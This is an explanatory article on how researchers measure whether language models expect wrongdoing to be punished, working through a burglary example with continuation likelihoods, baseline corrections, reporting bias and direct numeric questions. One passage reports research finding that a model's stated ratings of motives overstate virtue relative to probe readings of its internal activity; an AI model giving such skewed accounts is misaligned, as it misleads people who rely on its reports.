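# Measuring whether language models expect wrongdoing to be punished

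## What it means for a language model to expect punishment

A large language model is a program that learns to continue text by training on an enormous amount of it. Much of that text, including court reports, novels and forum posts, describes wrongdoing and its consequences, so a model has to assign probabilities to what happens to wrongdoers to continue text well. A model's sanction expectation is the probability, stated or implied by its output, that someone will sanction a described wrong. A sanction is any harm or burden that others impose on a wrongdoer because of the wrong. It can be formal (arrest, charge, conviction) or informal (confrontation, gossip, exclusion).

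Suppose a man forces the back door of an empty house one afternoon and takes a laptop and some jewellery. To measure whether a language model expects him to be punished, a researcher can give it the story so far and compare the probabilities it assigns to "the police arrested him a week later" and "nobody ever found out", ask it for the percentage chance that he will be punished, or have it finish the story a few hundred times and count the endings in which he is. These methods can give different answers, partly because of how models work and partly because "will he be punished?" is a poorly posed question that combines several better ones.

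### Tokens, base models and chat models

Models read and write in tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. Given some text, a model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To write, it picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Katz (2026), in *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains*, uses the example "The capital of France is", after which a competent model gives "Paris" a far higher probability than "Tokyo". Researchers often convert the probability into surprisal, its negative logarithm, which is zero for a certain token and grows as the token becomes less likely. Katz uses "surprise" only in this technical sense, and cautions that "Paris" may get a high probability because the model has picked up a fact about France, or just because sentences like that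 tend to end in "Paris". The same caveat matters when measuring whether a model expects punishment.

A base model has been trained only to predict the next token. A chat model is a base model that its developer has trained further (post-training) to follow instructions and answer as an assistant. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) describes the usual method as supervised fine-tuning followed by optimisation towards answers that people prefer. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) relays one account of the difference, in which the first training teaches a model a range of characters and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Depending on what the opening sounds like, a base model might continue the text about the burglary as a crime novelist would, or a local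 reporter, or the burglar boasting online, while a chat model asked what happens to the man answers as the Assistant.

### Arrest, conviction and friends

Criminologists have long distinguished the likelihood of punishment from its harshness. In *Deterrence*, Nagin defines certainty as the probability of a legal sanction given that someone commits the crime, and severity as how onerous the consequences are if a sanction is imposed. A sanction expectation is about certainty, but it covers informal sanctions as well as legal ones. A model that gives the burglar a 90% chance of a small fine therefore has a much higher sanction expectation than one that gives him a 5% chance of ten years in prison. A question like "how much trouble is he in?" would mix certainty with severity.

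Nagin breaks the certainty of punishment into conditional probabilities, starting with apprehension, then conviction given apprehension, and so on. Informal sanctions also depend partly on arrest, which may bring censure from friends and family whatever a court does later. But friends can also find out without the police, for instance when the man tries to sell one of them the laptop. Suppose, using invented numbers, that he has a 15% chance of arrest and that half of arrests lead to conviction. Suppose too that his friends turn on him with probability 80% if the police arrest him and 20% if they don't.

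| What counts as punishment | Working | Chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Arrest | 0.15 | 15% |
| Conviction | 0.15 × 0.5 | 7.5% |
| His friends turn on him | 0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2 | 29% |
| Arrest, or his friends turn on him | 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.2 | 32% |

Someone with a consistent picture of the case could therefore answer 7.5% or 32%, and two studies of the same model could report those two figures without contradicting each other. Real statistics also correspond to particular rows. For example, the US clearance rate, which is the share of recorded crimes that police close by an arrest or by exceptional means, is close to the top row.

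The table leaves out the man's private shame because nobody imposes it on him. Where he feels shame in front of his friends, only what the friends do counts. Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Right and Wrong*, make a similar distinction in a dataset of 450 everyday norm violations. They record what the violator feels (shame, guilt, embarrassment) separately from what observers do, and they count five kinds of behaviour as sanctions: gossip, verbal confrontation, physical confrontation, informing an authority and staying away. Doing nothing, praising and celebrating do not count as sanctions. Informing an authority is partly informal and partly formal, because a neighbour who phones the police starts a process that only the police and courts can finish.

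### What would happen, what should happen and what gets written down

For each violation, Rai and colleagues asked both what observers would do (a descriptive expectation) and what they should do (an injunctive expectation). This distinction matters because the answers can differ. People expected gossip, for example, but did not think it should happen. The reverse is probably true of the burglary. Nearly everyone would say that the police should catch the man, but whether they would depends on fingerprints, cameras and luck.

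A model's output can mix what is usual with what is ideal, even when the question is plainly about one of them. In *Exploring Value Biases*, Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 for the average amount of some everyday thing, then the ideal amount, then the first number that came to mind. In 24 of 36 categories, the first number fell on the ideal side of the average. For the number of times a parent punishes a child in a month, GPT-4 gave an average of about 5, an ideal of 0 and a first number of 3.3. Some of this looks like an artefact, since the first numbers cluster around 3 whatever the unit, and include 3.7 for calories in a day.

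Their other, cleaner experiment used an invented hobby, "glubbing". They showed GPT-4 the weekly hours of a hundred people, with a grade for each. GPT-4 reported the average accurately, but the first number it gave was shifted towards the hours with better grades. If the same shift affects predictions about burglary, where the approved outcome is that the thief is caught, it would raise the model's estimate of how often thieves are caught. Shapira and colleagues argue that post-training has a related effect, pulling a model's predictions towards how people ought to behave.

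Burglars also get caught at a different rate in writing than in reality. An unsolved break-in may leave one line in a police log, while a solved one can produce an arrest report, a trial report and an appeal. In detective fiction, the detective usually finds the culprit. Reporting bias is the gap between how often things happen and how often people write about them. A model trained on text learns mainly from the frequencies in text, so the high probability it assigns to "the police arrested him" may be a poor estimate of how real burglaries end, even if it accurately reflects how written accounts of them end.

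Official records are also incomplete, since they omit crimes that victims never report to the police. In *Law in Silico*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had models play citizens of four countries in tempting situations and compared the resulting crime rates with official ones. They attribute the excessively high simulated rates in developing countries to under-recording, but that explanation is hard to accept for some of the figures. Llama 3.3 70B produced an assault rate of 0.41 in one developing country, against a recorded 0.0003, and its rate in a developed country was also too high, by a factor of about 46. Much of the gap must come from model error and from comparing a rate per tempting situation with a rate per person.

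### In what sense a model expects anything

Saying that a model expects the burglar to escape need not imply that it has an inner life. Lopez-Sola and colleagues use "belief" in a functional sense, in which a model believes something to the extent that attributing the belief to it helps explain and predict its behaviour. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adopts the same view from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Sceptics can accept this usage because it does not require models to genuinely possess intentionality, for which *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) finds no strong evidence. The functional sense does require that the predictions be accurate, which can be tested.

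In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether one hidden number per case, between 0 and 1, could account for both a model's probability judgments and its decisions. They gave a range of models 500 cases in each of three domains: screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the werewolf in a party game of hidden roles, and forecasting social science experiments. They collected 16 responses per case, some of them probability judgments and the rest decisions, including bets at stated odds. They then inferred the hidden number from some responses and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, it ranked the held-out responses correctly about 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The predictions were much less accurate for weak models.

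A bet on the burglary that wins *r* pounds if the police arrest the man, and loses one pound if they don't, is worth taking when the chance of arrest exceeds 1/(*r* + 1). A model that puts the chance at 15% should refuse the bet at odds of 2 to 1 (which need a 33% chance) and 4 to 1 (20%), and accept it at 9 to 1 (10%). If it does, and its other decisions also fit a chance of about 15%, it is useful to describe the model as expecting a 15% chance of arrest. If it states 15% but accepts at 2 to 1, the stated figure is a poor guide to its decisions.

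Smolin and Wilder found that in the best models one stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other responses together. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result from a different test, which infers a model's belief from the threshold at which its decision flips. The inferred beliefs were closer to the stated ones in Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.5 than in Llama 4 and Qwen 3.6. Neither work covers punishment, but both make it reasonable to take a strong model's stated percentage seriously.

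The expectation may still be more specific to one conversation than characteristic of the model. When Smolin and Wilder let two models reason in writing before giving a probability, roughly half of the variation in the answers to a single case came from differences in the reasoning the model wrote. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* adds that context easily changes a model's beliefs, and that models readily take the description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. For example, if a burglary is described in the voice of a hard-boiled detective, the model may give the probability of punishment that the detective would give.

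### Why implied and stated expectations come apart

A model can describe a distribution but fail to produce it. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. It answered A in all 200 separate calls. When asked in a single call to describe the distribution, it gave 70% and 30%. A chat model could likewise put the burglar's chance of arrest at 15%, then write 200 endings in which he always gets away or is always arrested.

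This result is consistent with Smolin and Wilder's. In their tests, stronger models came closer to acting on a threshold, always choosing one way above it and the other way below. That is sensible for making a decision, but it means that counting outcomes won't recover the model's probabilities. A model that assigns arrest a 15% chance and always writes the more likely ending will never write an arrest.

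The figures a model states can also be distorted. Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, had Gemma 4 12B rate the motives of a doctor who reports a colleague's billing fraud, and compared the ratings with readings from linear probes, simple classifiers that estimate a quantity from a model's internal activity. The ratings were well above the probe readings for duty and concern for others, but did not detectably differ from them for self-interest and intent to harm. Nobody seems to have made the same comparison for the chance of punishment. A chat model might also overstate the chance that wrongdoing is punished, but that is a guess.

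### Where the quantity matters

Simulation is the clearest case. In *Law in Silico*, a simulated citizen's profile can include a "punishment impression", a line about the consequences of crime, which Wang and colleagues varied over six levels. With the model Qwen2.5 72B, crime rose sharply when citizens were told that people rarely get in trouble, and fell to zero once they were told that serious consequences were likely. The levels mix certainty with severity, so their effects can't be separated. Without the line, the agents relied on the model's default assumptions, and their crime rates were closest to those under the milder levels. Any society simulated with language models includes a default of this kind, whether or not anyone has measured it.

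The default matters because perceived risk also matters for people. Tyler (2024), in *Perceptual Deterrence*, calls perceived certainty of punishment the most important factor in deterrence, and the US National Institute of Justice, in *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), rates the chance of being caught as a far stronger deterrent than the punishment itself. The institute draws on an earlier essay by Nagin, so this is not independent support. A change in perceived risk does not always change behaviour. Nagin cites a survey in which young men raised their estimate of the chance of jail for car theft by 5.2 percentage points when they reached the age at which adult courts take over, but there was no convincing evidence that they offended less. A simulated population that responds consistently to every change in risk may therefore be unrealistic.

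People also ask chat models for advice, such as whether to report a theft or how friends will react to something they did. Rai and colleagues found that models over-predict sanctions by bystanders, and they worry that users could come to think their communities are harsher than they are. The harm is milder in fiction, where the problem is mostly that burglary stories all end the same way.

There is little direct evidence on these questions. No study appears to have tested the same models on the same wrongs using all three methods (continuation likelihood, numeric estimate and story completion). Most of what researchers know comes from related work on bystander reactions, generated fiction, numeric estimation and belief elicitation, and applying any of those results to the man with the laptop requires an extra assumption.

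## Comparing the likelihood of punished and unpunished continuations

A researcher can measure a sanction expectation without asking the model a question, by giving it the story of the burglary, adding an ending, and reading off the probability that the model assigns to each token of that ending. This takes one pass through the model per ending and works on base models as well as chat models. However, Kauf, Lenci and colleagues (2024), in *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility*, note that token probabilities are becoming harder to get for newer models, so the method mostly suits models whose weights anyone can download.

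### From token probabilities to a percentage

The researcher first writes a context, here the story of the man, the back door and the laptop, and stops before revealing what happens to him. The researcher then writes matched pairs of endings that differ in the outcome and in as little else as possible. "He was arrested." and "He was never caught." make a reasonable pair. "He spent the money on a holiday in Portugal." would be a poor match for "He was arrested." because a difference between their scores could come from the holiday.

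Call the context *c* and the punished ending *A*, with tokens *a*₁ to *a*ₙ. The model supplies a probability for each token given everything before it. The probability of the whole ending is the product of these, and since the product is tiny, researchers add the logarithms instead:

log P(*A* | *c*) = log P(*a*₁ | *c*) + log P(*a*₂ | *c*, *a*₁) + … + log P(*a*ₙ | *c*, *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ₋₁)

The sum is negative, and the closer it is to zero, the likelier the ending. If *B* is the unpunished ending, the relative probability of punishment is

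P(*A* | *c*) / (P(*A* | *c*) + P(*B* | *c*)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*d*)), where *d* = log P(*A* | *c*) − log P(*B* | *c*)

Suppose that "He was arrested." scores −9.2 and "He was never caught." scores −9.9. (These figures and all the burglary scores below are invented.) The difference of 0.7 makes the arrest sentence about twice as likely as the other and gives it a relative probability of 1 / (1 + exp(−0.7)), or 67%.

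That share covers only two sentences. A log probability of −9.2 is about 1 in 10,000, and −9.9 is about 1 in 20,000, so together they account for roughly 0.015% of the probability of all possible continuations. The rest may not divide between arrest and escape in the same proportion.

### Subtracting a baseline

"He was arrested." might score well simply because it is a common sentence. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, proposed a correction for this, which they call domain conditional pointwise mutual information. It compares the ending's probability after the real context with its probability after a short neutral one, *c*₀:

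corrected score of *A* = log P(*A* | *c*) − log P(*A* | *c*₀)

For the burglary, the neutral context could be "This is what happened to him in the end." Suppose that in this context "He was arrested." scores −10.4 and "He was never caught." scores −11.6. The corrected scores are then −9.2 + 10.4 = 1.2 for arrest and −9.9 + 11.6 = 1.7 for escape. Arrest now scores 0.5 lower than escape, so the same formula gives it 38%.

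The correction reverses the answer because the arrest sentence was already more likely after the neutral context. Its log probability was 1.2 higher there, a relative probability of 77%, and only 0.7 higher after the burglary. The burglary made both sentences more likely, but it multiplied the probability of "He was arrested." by 3.3 and that of "He was never caught." by 5.5. The correction subtracts the difference measured after the neutral context, which leaves only the change due to the burglary.

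The 67% shows which of the two sentences is likelier to come next. The 38% shows how the probability would split between them if they had been equally likely before the burglary was taken into account, so it reflects which sentence the burglary favours and isn't a 38% chance of arrest. By Bayes' rule, it also compares how probable this story would be as the opening, given each ending.

Whether a researcher should correct for the baseline difference between the two endings depends on what causes it. Some of it is irrelevant, such as the effect of "arrested" being a common word. But some of it may be the expectation the researcher wants to measure. If a model assigns a high probability to people in stories being arrested whatever they have done, that is part of its expectations about punishment, and the correction removes it. A researcher who only wants to know whether a model treats burglary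 as riskier than fraud can skip the correction if the same two endings follow both crimes, because the baseline is then identical and cancels when the researcher compares the two differences in log probability.

The choice of neutral context also matters. Holtzman and colleagues found that the probability of an answer with no context at all varied wildly, so they used a short string from the task, usually the last words of the question (for questions about causes, the word "because"). A "neutral" context that mentions a police investigation would already make arrest more likely. If it raised the baseline for "He was arrested." from −10.4 to −9.4 and left the other baseline unchanged, the corrected figure for the same burglary would fall from 38% to 18%.

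On GPT-2 and GPT-3, the correction gave the best or joint best accuracy on 63 to 87% of the multiple-choice tests, depending on the size of the model. The test most like the burglary example asks for the right ending to a short story. The largest GPT-3 scored 79% on it with plain probabilities and 84% with corrected ones. On another test, which asks for the right continuation of a passage, the correction scored 54%, against 77% for the average log probability per token. Holtzman and colleagues think this is because many of the wrong continuations in that test are strange in themselves, so a continuation's own likelihood is useful evidence. These are old models, and the tests measure only whether a model picks the one right answer, so a correction that improves accuracy on them may not give arrest and escape the right shares of probability.

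### Many wordings, different lengths

Different wordings of one outcome compete for the same probability, and Holtzman and colleagues were trying to solve this problem. In one of their examples, a bar closes because "it was 3 AM", which GPT-3 gives a log probability of about −16. It gives "it was 3:30 AM" about −20, making that wording about 55 times less likely, although it is just as good an explanation. When they reversed the order and scored "the bar closed" after each explanation, its log probability was about −12 both times.

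An outcome with many common wordings therefore looks unlikely if the researcher scores only one of them. The obvious remedy is to write several endings for each outcome and add up their probabilities (not their logarithms):

P(outcome | *c*) ≈ P(*A*₁ | *c*) + P(*A*₂ | *c*) + … + P(*A*ₖ | *c*)

| Outcome | Ending | Log probability | Chance per 100,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Punished | He was arrested. | −9.2 | 10.1 |
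| Punished | The police caught him. | −9.8 | 5.5 |
| Punished | He went to prison. | −10.6 | 2.5 |
| Unpunished | He was never caught. | −9.9 | 5.0 |
| Unpunished | He got away with it. | −9.3 | 9.1 |
| Unpunished | Nobody ever found out. | −9.5 | 7.5 |

The punished endings add up to 18.1 and the unpunished ones to 21.6, so the relative probability of punishment is 46%. The original pair gave 67% because "He was arrested." is the usual way to describe punishment, while the probability of escape is spread over several phrases.

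The probabilities of different endings can be added only if the endings don't overlap, so each needs its full stop. Without it, the probability of "He was arrested" includes every sentence that begins that way, and that of "He was never caught" includes "He was never caught without an umbrella again". The lists should also be about equally thorough, since listing ten ways to say "arrested" and three ways to say "escaped" inflates the total for arrest relative to escape. Some sentences, such as "The police questioned him for hours", fit on neither list. Wagner and Abend (2025) raise the same difficulty in *Express Your Doubts* when they ask where "probably heads" belongs when adding up the ways to report a coin toss.

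Longer endings also tend to score lower, because each extra token multiplies the probability by another number below one. A common fix is to divide the log probability by the number of tokens. If "He was arrested." has four tokens (counting the full stop) and "He was never caught." has five, the averages are −2.30 and −1.98, so escape now scores higher. The same formula would convert these averages to 42% for arrest. That figure can be used to rank endings, but it isn't a probability, because an average per token is no longer the log probability of any event. Keeping the endings short and equal in length is better than adjusting the scores afterwards.

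Another reason to keep continuations short is that their later words can depend more on their earlier words than on the context. Kauf, Lenci and colleagues gave models sentences such as "The girl had a little beak and a bright yellow tail", sometimes after a line saying that the girl had dressed up as a canary and sometimes after an irrelevant line about a cute child. The word "beak" was more probable after the canary line in 90 to 99% of cases, but the whole sentence was more probable in only 76 to 84%. Once "beak" had appeared, the yellow tail was no longer very unlikely in either context. Similarly, most of the tokens in "He was arrested and taken to the station in handcuffs" depend on the word "arrested" and hardly at all on the burglary, so it may be cleaner to score only the word that decides the outcome.

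### When the outcome comes later

Even with a good set of endings, the comparison assumes that the next sentence will reveal what happens to the man. After a paragraph in which he leaves with the laptop, the next sentence is more likely to be about something else, such as his car. The six endings in the table have a combined probability of about 0.04%, so the comparison uses only a tiny share of the model's possible continuations. Adding "Six months later," to the context would help, but it would also change the kind of text, since that phrase tends to appear in stories that go on to report an outcome.

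Sampling longer continuations avoids this. The researcher has the model continue the text for about a page, many times, and counts how often the police arrest the man, in whatever words and at whatever point. If they arrest him in 30 of 200 continuations, the estimate is 15%, with a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points. The researcher doesn't need a list of endings, but someone has to read each continuation and decide whether the police arrest the man.

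A compromise is to sample the middle of the story and score the endings. If *s*₁ to *s*ₘ are the sampled middles, then

P(*A* | *c*) ≈ (P(*A* | *c*, *s*₁) + … + P(*A* | *c*, *s*ₘ)) / *m*

and likewise for *B*, after which the two averages go into the formula for relative probability. This takes in many routes to an arrest, but it has a trap. If the police have already handcuffed the man on the sampled page, "He was arrested." may become less likely, because it repeats what the reader knows. The endings should then be lines that would be natural either way, such as the last line of a summary of the case.

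### Do these probabilities track what is plausible?

To test whether log probabilities reflect plausibility, researchers have mostly given a model two similar sentences and checked whether the more plausible one gets the higher probability. Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2022), in *Event knowledge in large language models*, did this with five models trained only to predict words. When one sentence described something impossible ("The laptop bought the teacher"), the models ranked 96% of pairs correctly on average. When both events were possible but one was unlikely ("The boy tutored the nanny"), they ranked 78% correctly, compared with 95% for people. This gap was smaller for larger models but did not disappear.

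Getting arrested and getting away with it are both possible, so the burglary example falls on the harder side of that gap. It is probably harder still because neither outcome is odd. A few of the test sentences do involve sanctions. Models averaged 85% on one small set, which included "The cop is arresting the criminal" and its reverse, while people got everything right. At most two of the five models gave "The principal scolded the child" a higher probability than "The child scolded the principal". But these sentences test who punishes whom rather than whether anyone gets punished.

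The same work shows how much wording matters. Swapping the nouns in "The teacher bought the laptop" produces nonsense from the same words, yet the model scores of such pairs were correlated, at 0.57 to 0.95, while people's ratings were not. "The instructor purchased the computer" means nearly the same thing as the original sentence, but the model scores of pairs like these correlated at only 0.27 to 0.56, compared with 0.90 for people's ratings. This is the best argument for scoring a set of paraphrases for each outcome, because the score of a single sentence reflects its wording at least as much as the outcome it describes.

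Kauf, Lenci and colleagues later compared base models with instruction-tuned (chat) versions of the same models. All were small, at 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). These are the percentages of pairs that each version ranked correctly when the less plausible event was unlikely but possible:

| Model | Base version | Instruction-tuned version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral | 82% | 73% |
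| Falcon | 79% | 74% |
| MPT | 71% | 71% |

Only Mistral's drop was statistically significant, and on two easier sets of sentences the versions differed by at most three points. Instruction tuning therefore preserved most of the information but did little to improve it, and the log probabilities were still a more consistent measure than the models' answers to direct questions.

In *Shades of Zero*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) completed each of 70 phrases, such as "baking a cake inside", with something probable (an oven), improbable (an airfryer), impossible (a freezer) or inconceivable (a sigh). In five models, from the smallest GPT-2 to Llama 3 70B, average surprisal per token rose at each step from probable to inconceivable, and it also predicted how likely people thought the events were. A program that only counted sequences of words in 2.6 trillion tokens of text couldn't separate the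 probable, improbable and impossible completions, so such counts alone don't explain the models' results.

*Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) tested 35 base models on sentence pairs, including some designed to mislead them. In one such pair, either an explorer or a brake gives a car a parking ticket. The explorer sentence is odd but possible, while the brake sentence is impossible but uses a word more closely related to cars. On pairs like this, every model gave the impossible sentence the higher probability at least half of the time. Increasing model size didn't help. In one family of models ranging from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, accuracy on these pairs never rose above chance during training.

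The results are compatible because Hu and colleagues report how models do on ordinary phrases, while Michaelov and colleagues looked for cases where relatedness and possibility favor different continuations. The burglary could easily be such a case. "Arrested" is related to burglary as "brake" is to cars, so a model might give it a high probability just because the story is about crime. Subtracting a baseline won't fix this and may make it worse, since the neutral context contains no crime words and the whole boost from relatedness remains after the subtraction. A better check is to change the story so that the man is a locksmith whom the owner has asked to force the door. If "He was arrested." still scores almost as well, the score had little to do with punishment.

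None of this work tests whether the percentages are accurate. A model could rank every pair correctly and still put the burglar's relative probability of arrest at 67% when the real figure was 15%.

### Reporting bias and the colour of bananas

A more basic obstacle would remain even if a model reproduced the statistics of its training text perfectly. Wagner and Abend argue that the probabilities of sentences match the probabilities of events only if the text consists of faithful reports by people who saw the outcome. The match also fails if the context makes the speaker someone who has to guess. A detective who thinks arrest is 60% likely and wants to be right should predict arrest every time, so a perfect model of such detectives would assign arrest a probability of nearly 100%. The context should therefore present the ending as something the narrator already knows.

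Narrators leave out things they know happened. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) explains this reporting bias with the example of breathing, which people do all the time but hardly ever write about. Researchers have most often studied the problem using colour, because the facts are easy to establish. In *The World of an Octopus* (2021), Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues had people rate how often 521 common objects appear in each of 11 colours, then compared the ratings with text and with models. In Google's collection of digitised books, "green banana" is more than four times as frequent as "yellow banana". Writers mention a colour when it is worth mentioning, so objects that come in any colour, such as shirts, had a colour word in front of them about 20% of the time, compared with only about 6% for objects with one usual colour.

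The models of the time inherited this. For objects with one usual colour, choosing the colour that most often precedes the object's name in books was right 44% of the time, while the best versions of GPT-2, RoBERTa and ALBERT were right 34% to 43% of the time. Their colour probabilities also followed the text more closely than they followed people's judgments.

Larger models later did much better. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) tested models with up to 540 billion parameters on the same objects. With five worked examples in the prompt, the largest GPT-3 got 82% of the single-colour objects right and the largest PaLM, a Google model, got 81%. These models had somehow learned that bananas are yellow from text that often mentions green bananas. As PaLM grew, its answers agreed more with people's and slightly less with the word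 counts.

I would not lean on that too heavily for crime.

Liu and colleagues used a prompt that began "It is known that most", which invited a general statement. They point out that the models may have learned that writers use "most" with typical colours and omit it when describing odd ones. A story about one burglar contains no such cue. A model could draw on criminologists' writing to complete "Most burglars are" and on novelists' writing to complete the story, and give opposite answers about whether burglars are punished.

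Colour may also be unusually easy to learn. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026), a paper on models trained on captioned images, notes that black shoes and a black horse are about the same colour, so a model can learn "black" from one and apply it to the other. The scenes described by "before a game" and "before an exam" look nothing alike, so a model that rarely sees such phrases has little to generalise from. Escaping punishment seems closer to the second case, because how it happens depends on the crime. A burglar might escape by leaving no fingerprints, and an embezzler because an auditor was careless.

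### Which way the bias should run for crime

No study appears to have measured reporting bias for punishment, so the following argument is untested. The banana example suggests that text should over-represent unusual outcomes. Most burglaries go unsolved, so the unusual outcome is an arrest. But people also write about unsolved crimes, and the two effects could in principle cancel out.

Suppose that police make an arrest in 150 of 1,000 burglaries, and that people write four texts about each solved burglary and one about each unsolved burglary. There are then 600 texts about solved burglaries and 850 about unsolved ones, so 41% of the texts involve an arrest, although only 15% of the burglaries did.

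The distortion is worse among texts that state the outcome. All of the 600 might mention the arrest, but escape is often too ordinary to mention. It may also not be known yet. A police log entry about a missing laptop doesn't say that nobody was ever caught, because nobody knows that on the day of the report. If a tenth of the 850 mention the escape, there are 85 statements of escape and 600 of arrest, so arrest makes up 88% of the total.

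Comparing the likelihoods of "He was arrested." and "He was never caught." covers only explicit outcomes, so a model that had learned these texts perfectly would give arrest a relative probability of about 88%. If whole continuations were sampled from the same model, about 41% would include an arrest and most of the others would leave the outcome unresolved. Neither figure is close to 15%, and the difference between them comes entirely from the choice of method, since the model is the same.

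Reporting bias could have the opposite effect for murder. Police solve a much larger share of murders than of burglaries, so unsolved murders are more unusual and attract books and podcasts. People often write that a killer was never caught. Reporting bias might therefore raise the apparent chance of punishment for minor crimes and lower it for some serious ones, which would make a model's expectations vary less across crimes than the real rates do. Detective fiction makes arrest seem more likely, but it is hard to say by how much.

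The context also biases the comparison. Someone who describes how a burglar forced the back door, what he took and in what order usually learned it from a trial or from the burglar, or made it up. Accounts of unsolved burglaries tend to describe what the victim found, such as a broken lock and a missing laptop. A researcher who adds detail about the burglar to make the story more vivid may therefore raise the probability the model assigns to arrest, even if none of the detail would have helped the police.

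## Asking for a number

With a direct question, the researcher doesn't have to match endings or choose a baseline. The researcher describes the burglary, asks the model how likely the police are to arrest the man, and reads the answer. This works with any chat model, even if its developer doesn't release token probabilities. The idea goes back at least to *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022), in which GPT-3 stated its confidence in its answers to arithmetic problems as a number ("61%") or a phrase ("medium confidence").

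The question can take several forms:

| Format | Request | Possible answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Percentage | What is the probability that the police arrest him for this burglary? | 14% |
| Frequency | Out of 100 such burglaries, in how many do the police arrest someone? | 14 |
| Range | Give a range that has a 90% chance of containing that number. | 7 to 23 |
| Weighted candidates | Give five estimates, with weights that sum to 1. | 5, 10, 14, 20 and 30, with most weight on 14 |
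| Verbal term | In a word or two, how likely is an arrest? | "Unlikely" |

Suppose that the model's median answer over many calls is 14 in 100. (All the burglary figures below are invented.)

### One answer, or all the possible answers

To give a percentage, the model only has to settle on one number and write it. The researcher sees one draw from a range of possible answers, and the next call might produce a different one. Suppose the model gives these answers with these probabilities:

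| Stated chance of arrest | 5% | 10% | 12% | 14% | 15% | 20% | 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probability that the model gives this answer | 8% | 22% | 18% | 9% | 25% | 8% | 10% |

The median is 14%, the most common answer is 15% and the mean is 16.4%. *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (2026) also distinguishes between these kinds of summary when it studies time series forecasts. The median is probably best for the burglary, because the occasional 50% has little effect on it. A researcher who asks only once has a one in ten chance of reporting that 50%.

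If the model's weights are public, the researcher can calculate the bottom row instead of sampling it. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, did this for models asked to pick a random whole number. The probability of the answer *n* is

P(*n*) = Σ P(*v* | prompt) × P(stop | prompt, *v*)

where the sum runs over the ways *v* of writing *n*, with and without a leading space. The second factor is the probability that the model stops there. It does the same job as the full stop in "He was arrested.", since without it the probability of "1" could include "14". For answers from 0 to 100, this takes about 200 short passes through the model.

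The method doesn't suit models that reason in writing before answering. Qwen3's first token, for example, is almost always the one that opens its reasoning, so numbers get a probability of practically zero unless the researcher turns reasoning off. The method can also fail with small models. *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (2024) found that OLMo 7B and Gemma 2B often gave negligible probability to every whole number from 0 to 100.

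*Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs* (2025) averages only the five most likely tokens, weighted by their probabilities. This fails if one of the five is a word. The formula also doesn't rescale the weights, so if the five tokens have 80% of the total probability, the average is 20% too low.

A narrow spread of answers doesn't show that a model's estimate is well founded. When Ansari made the chat version of Gemma 3 4B begin its reply with "Answer: ", it picked 17 as its random number between 1 and 30 with a probability that rounds to 1, though nothing about the question favours 17. A model that outputs 14% in every call may likewise just have a strong bias towards that number.

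### Refusals and round numbers

Some replies contain no number, because the model refuses or says that it depends. Ansari measures how likely a model is to give a valid number by adding up P(*n*) over all valid answers. Ansari dropped models with a total below 10%, because their numbers described so little of their behaviour. Among the chat models kept, the total ranged from 21% to nearly 100% for numbers up to 30.

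With sampled answers, the researcher can calculate how much the refusals might matter. Suppose 160 of 200 replies give a number, with the spread in the table above, and 40 don't. The median of the full 200 would be 15% if the 40 missing answers were all high, and 12% if they were all low. That difference is tolerable for one burglary, but refusals are a bigger problem for comparisons between crimes if the model refuses more often when the crime is violent, or when the question sounds like a burglar asking about his own chances. Forcing the model to start with a number removes the refusals, but the number it produces can mean very little.

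Round numbers are harder to interpret. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) explains that people treat multiples of 5 as approximate, so "50" can stand for 47, while "52" implies precision. If a model has learned this convention, its 15% may mean "somewhere in the teens", and the difference between 10% for burglary and 15% for fraud may be only one rounding step. Ansari's chat models, however, almost never used multiples of 10, presumably because round numbers don't look random. The use of round numbers therefore depends on the task, and a correction based on one task could make results from another less accurate. Allowing decimals, or asking for a number out of 1,000, at least lets the model be more precise.

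### Frequencies, ranges and weights

The phrase "out of 100 such burglaries" elicits an estimated rate for a class of cases instead of a chance for one man. A rate is easier to compare with official figures, but "such burglaries" could be read as all burglaries or only daytime ones through a back door. Whole-number answers out of 100 also can't distinguish a 0.2% chance of arrest from a 0.4% chance.

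Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, notes that people often reason better about base rates when a problem gives counts of cases instead of probabilities. That finding is about the information in the question, so it may not apply to the form of the answer.

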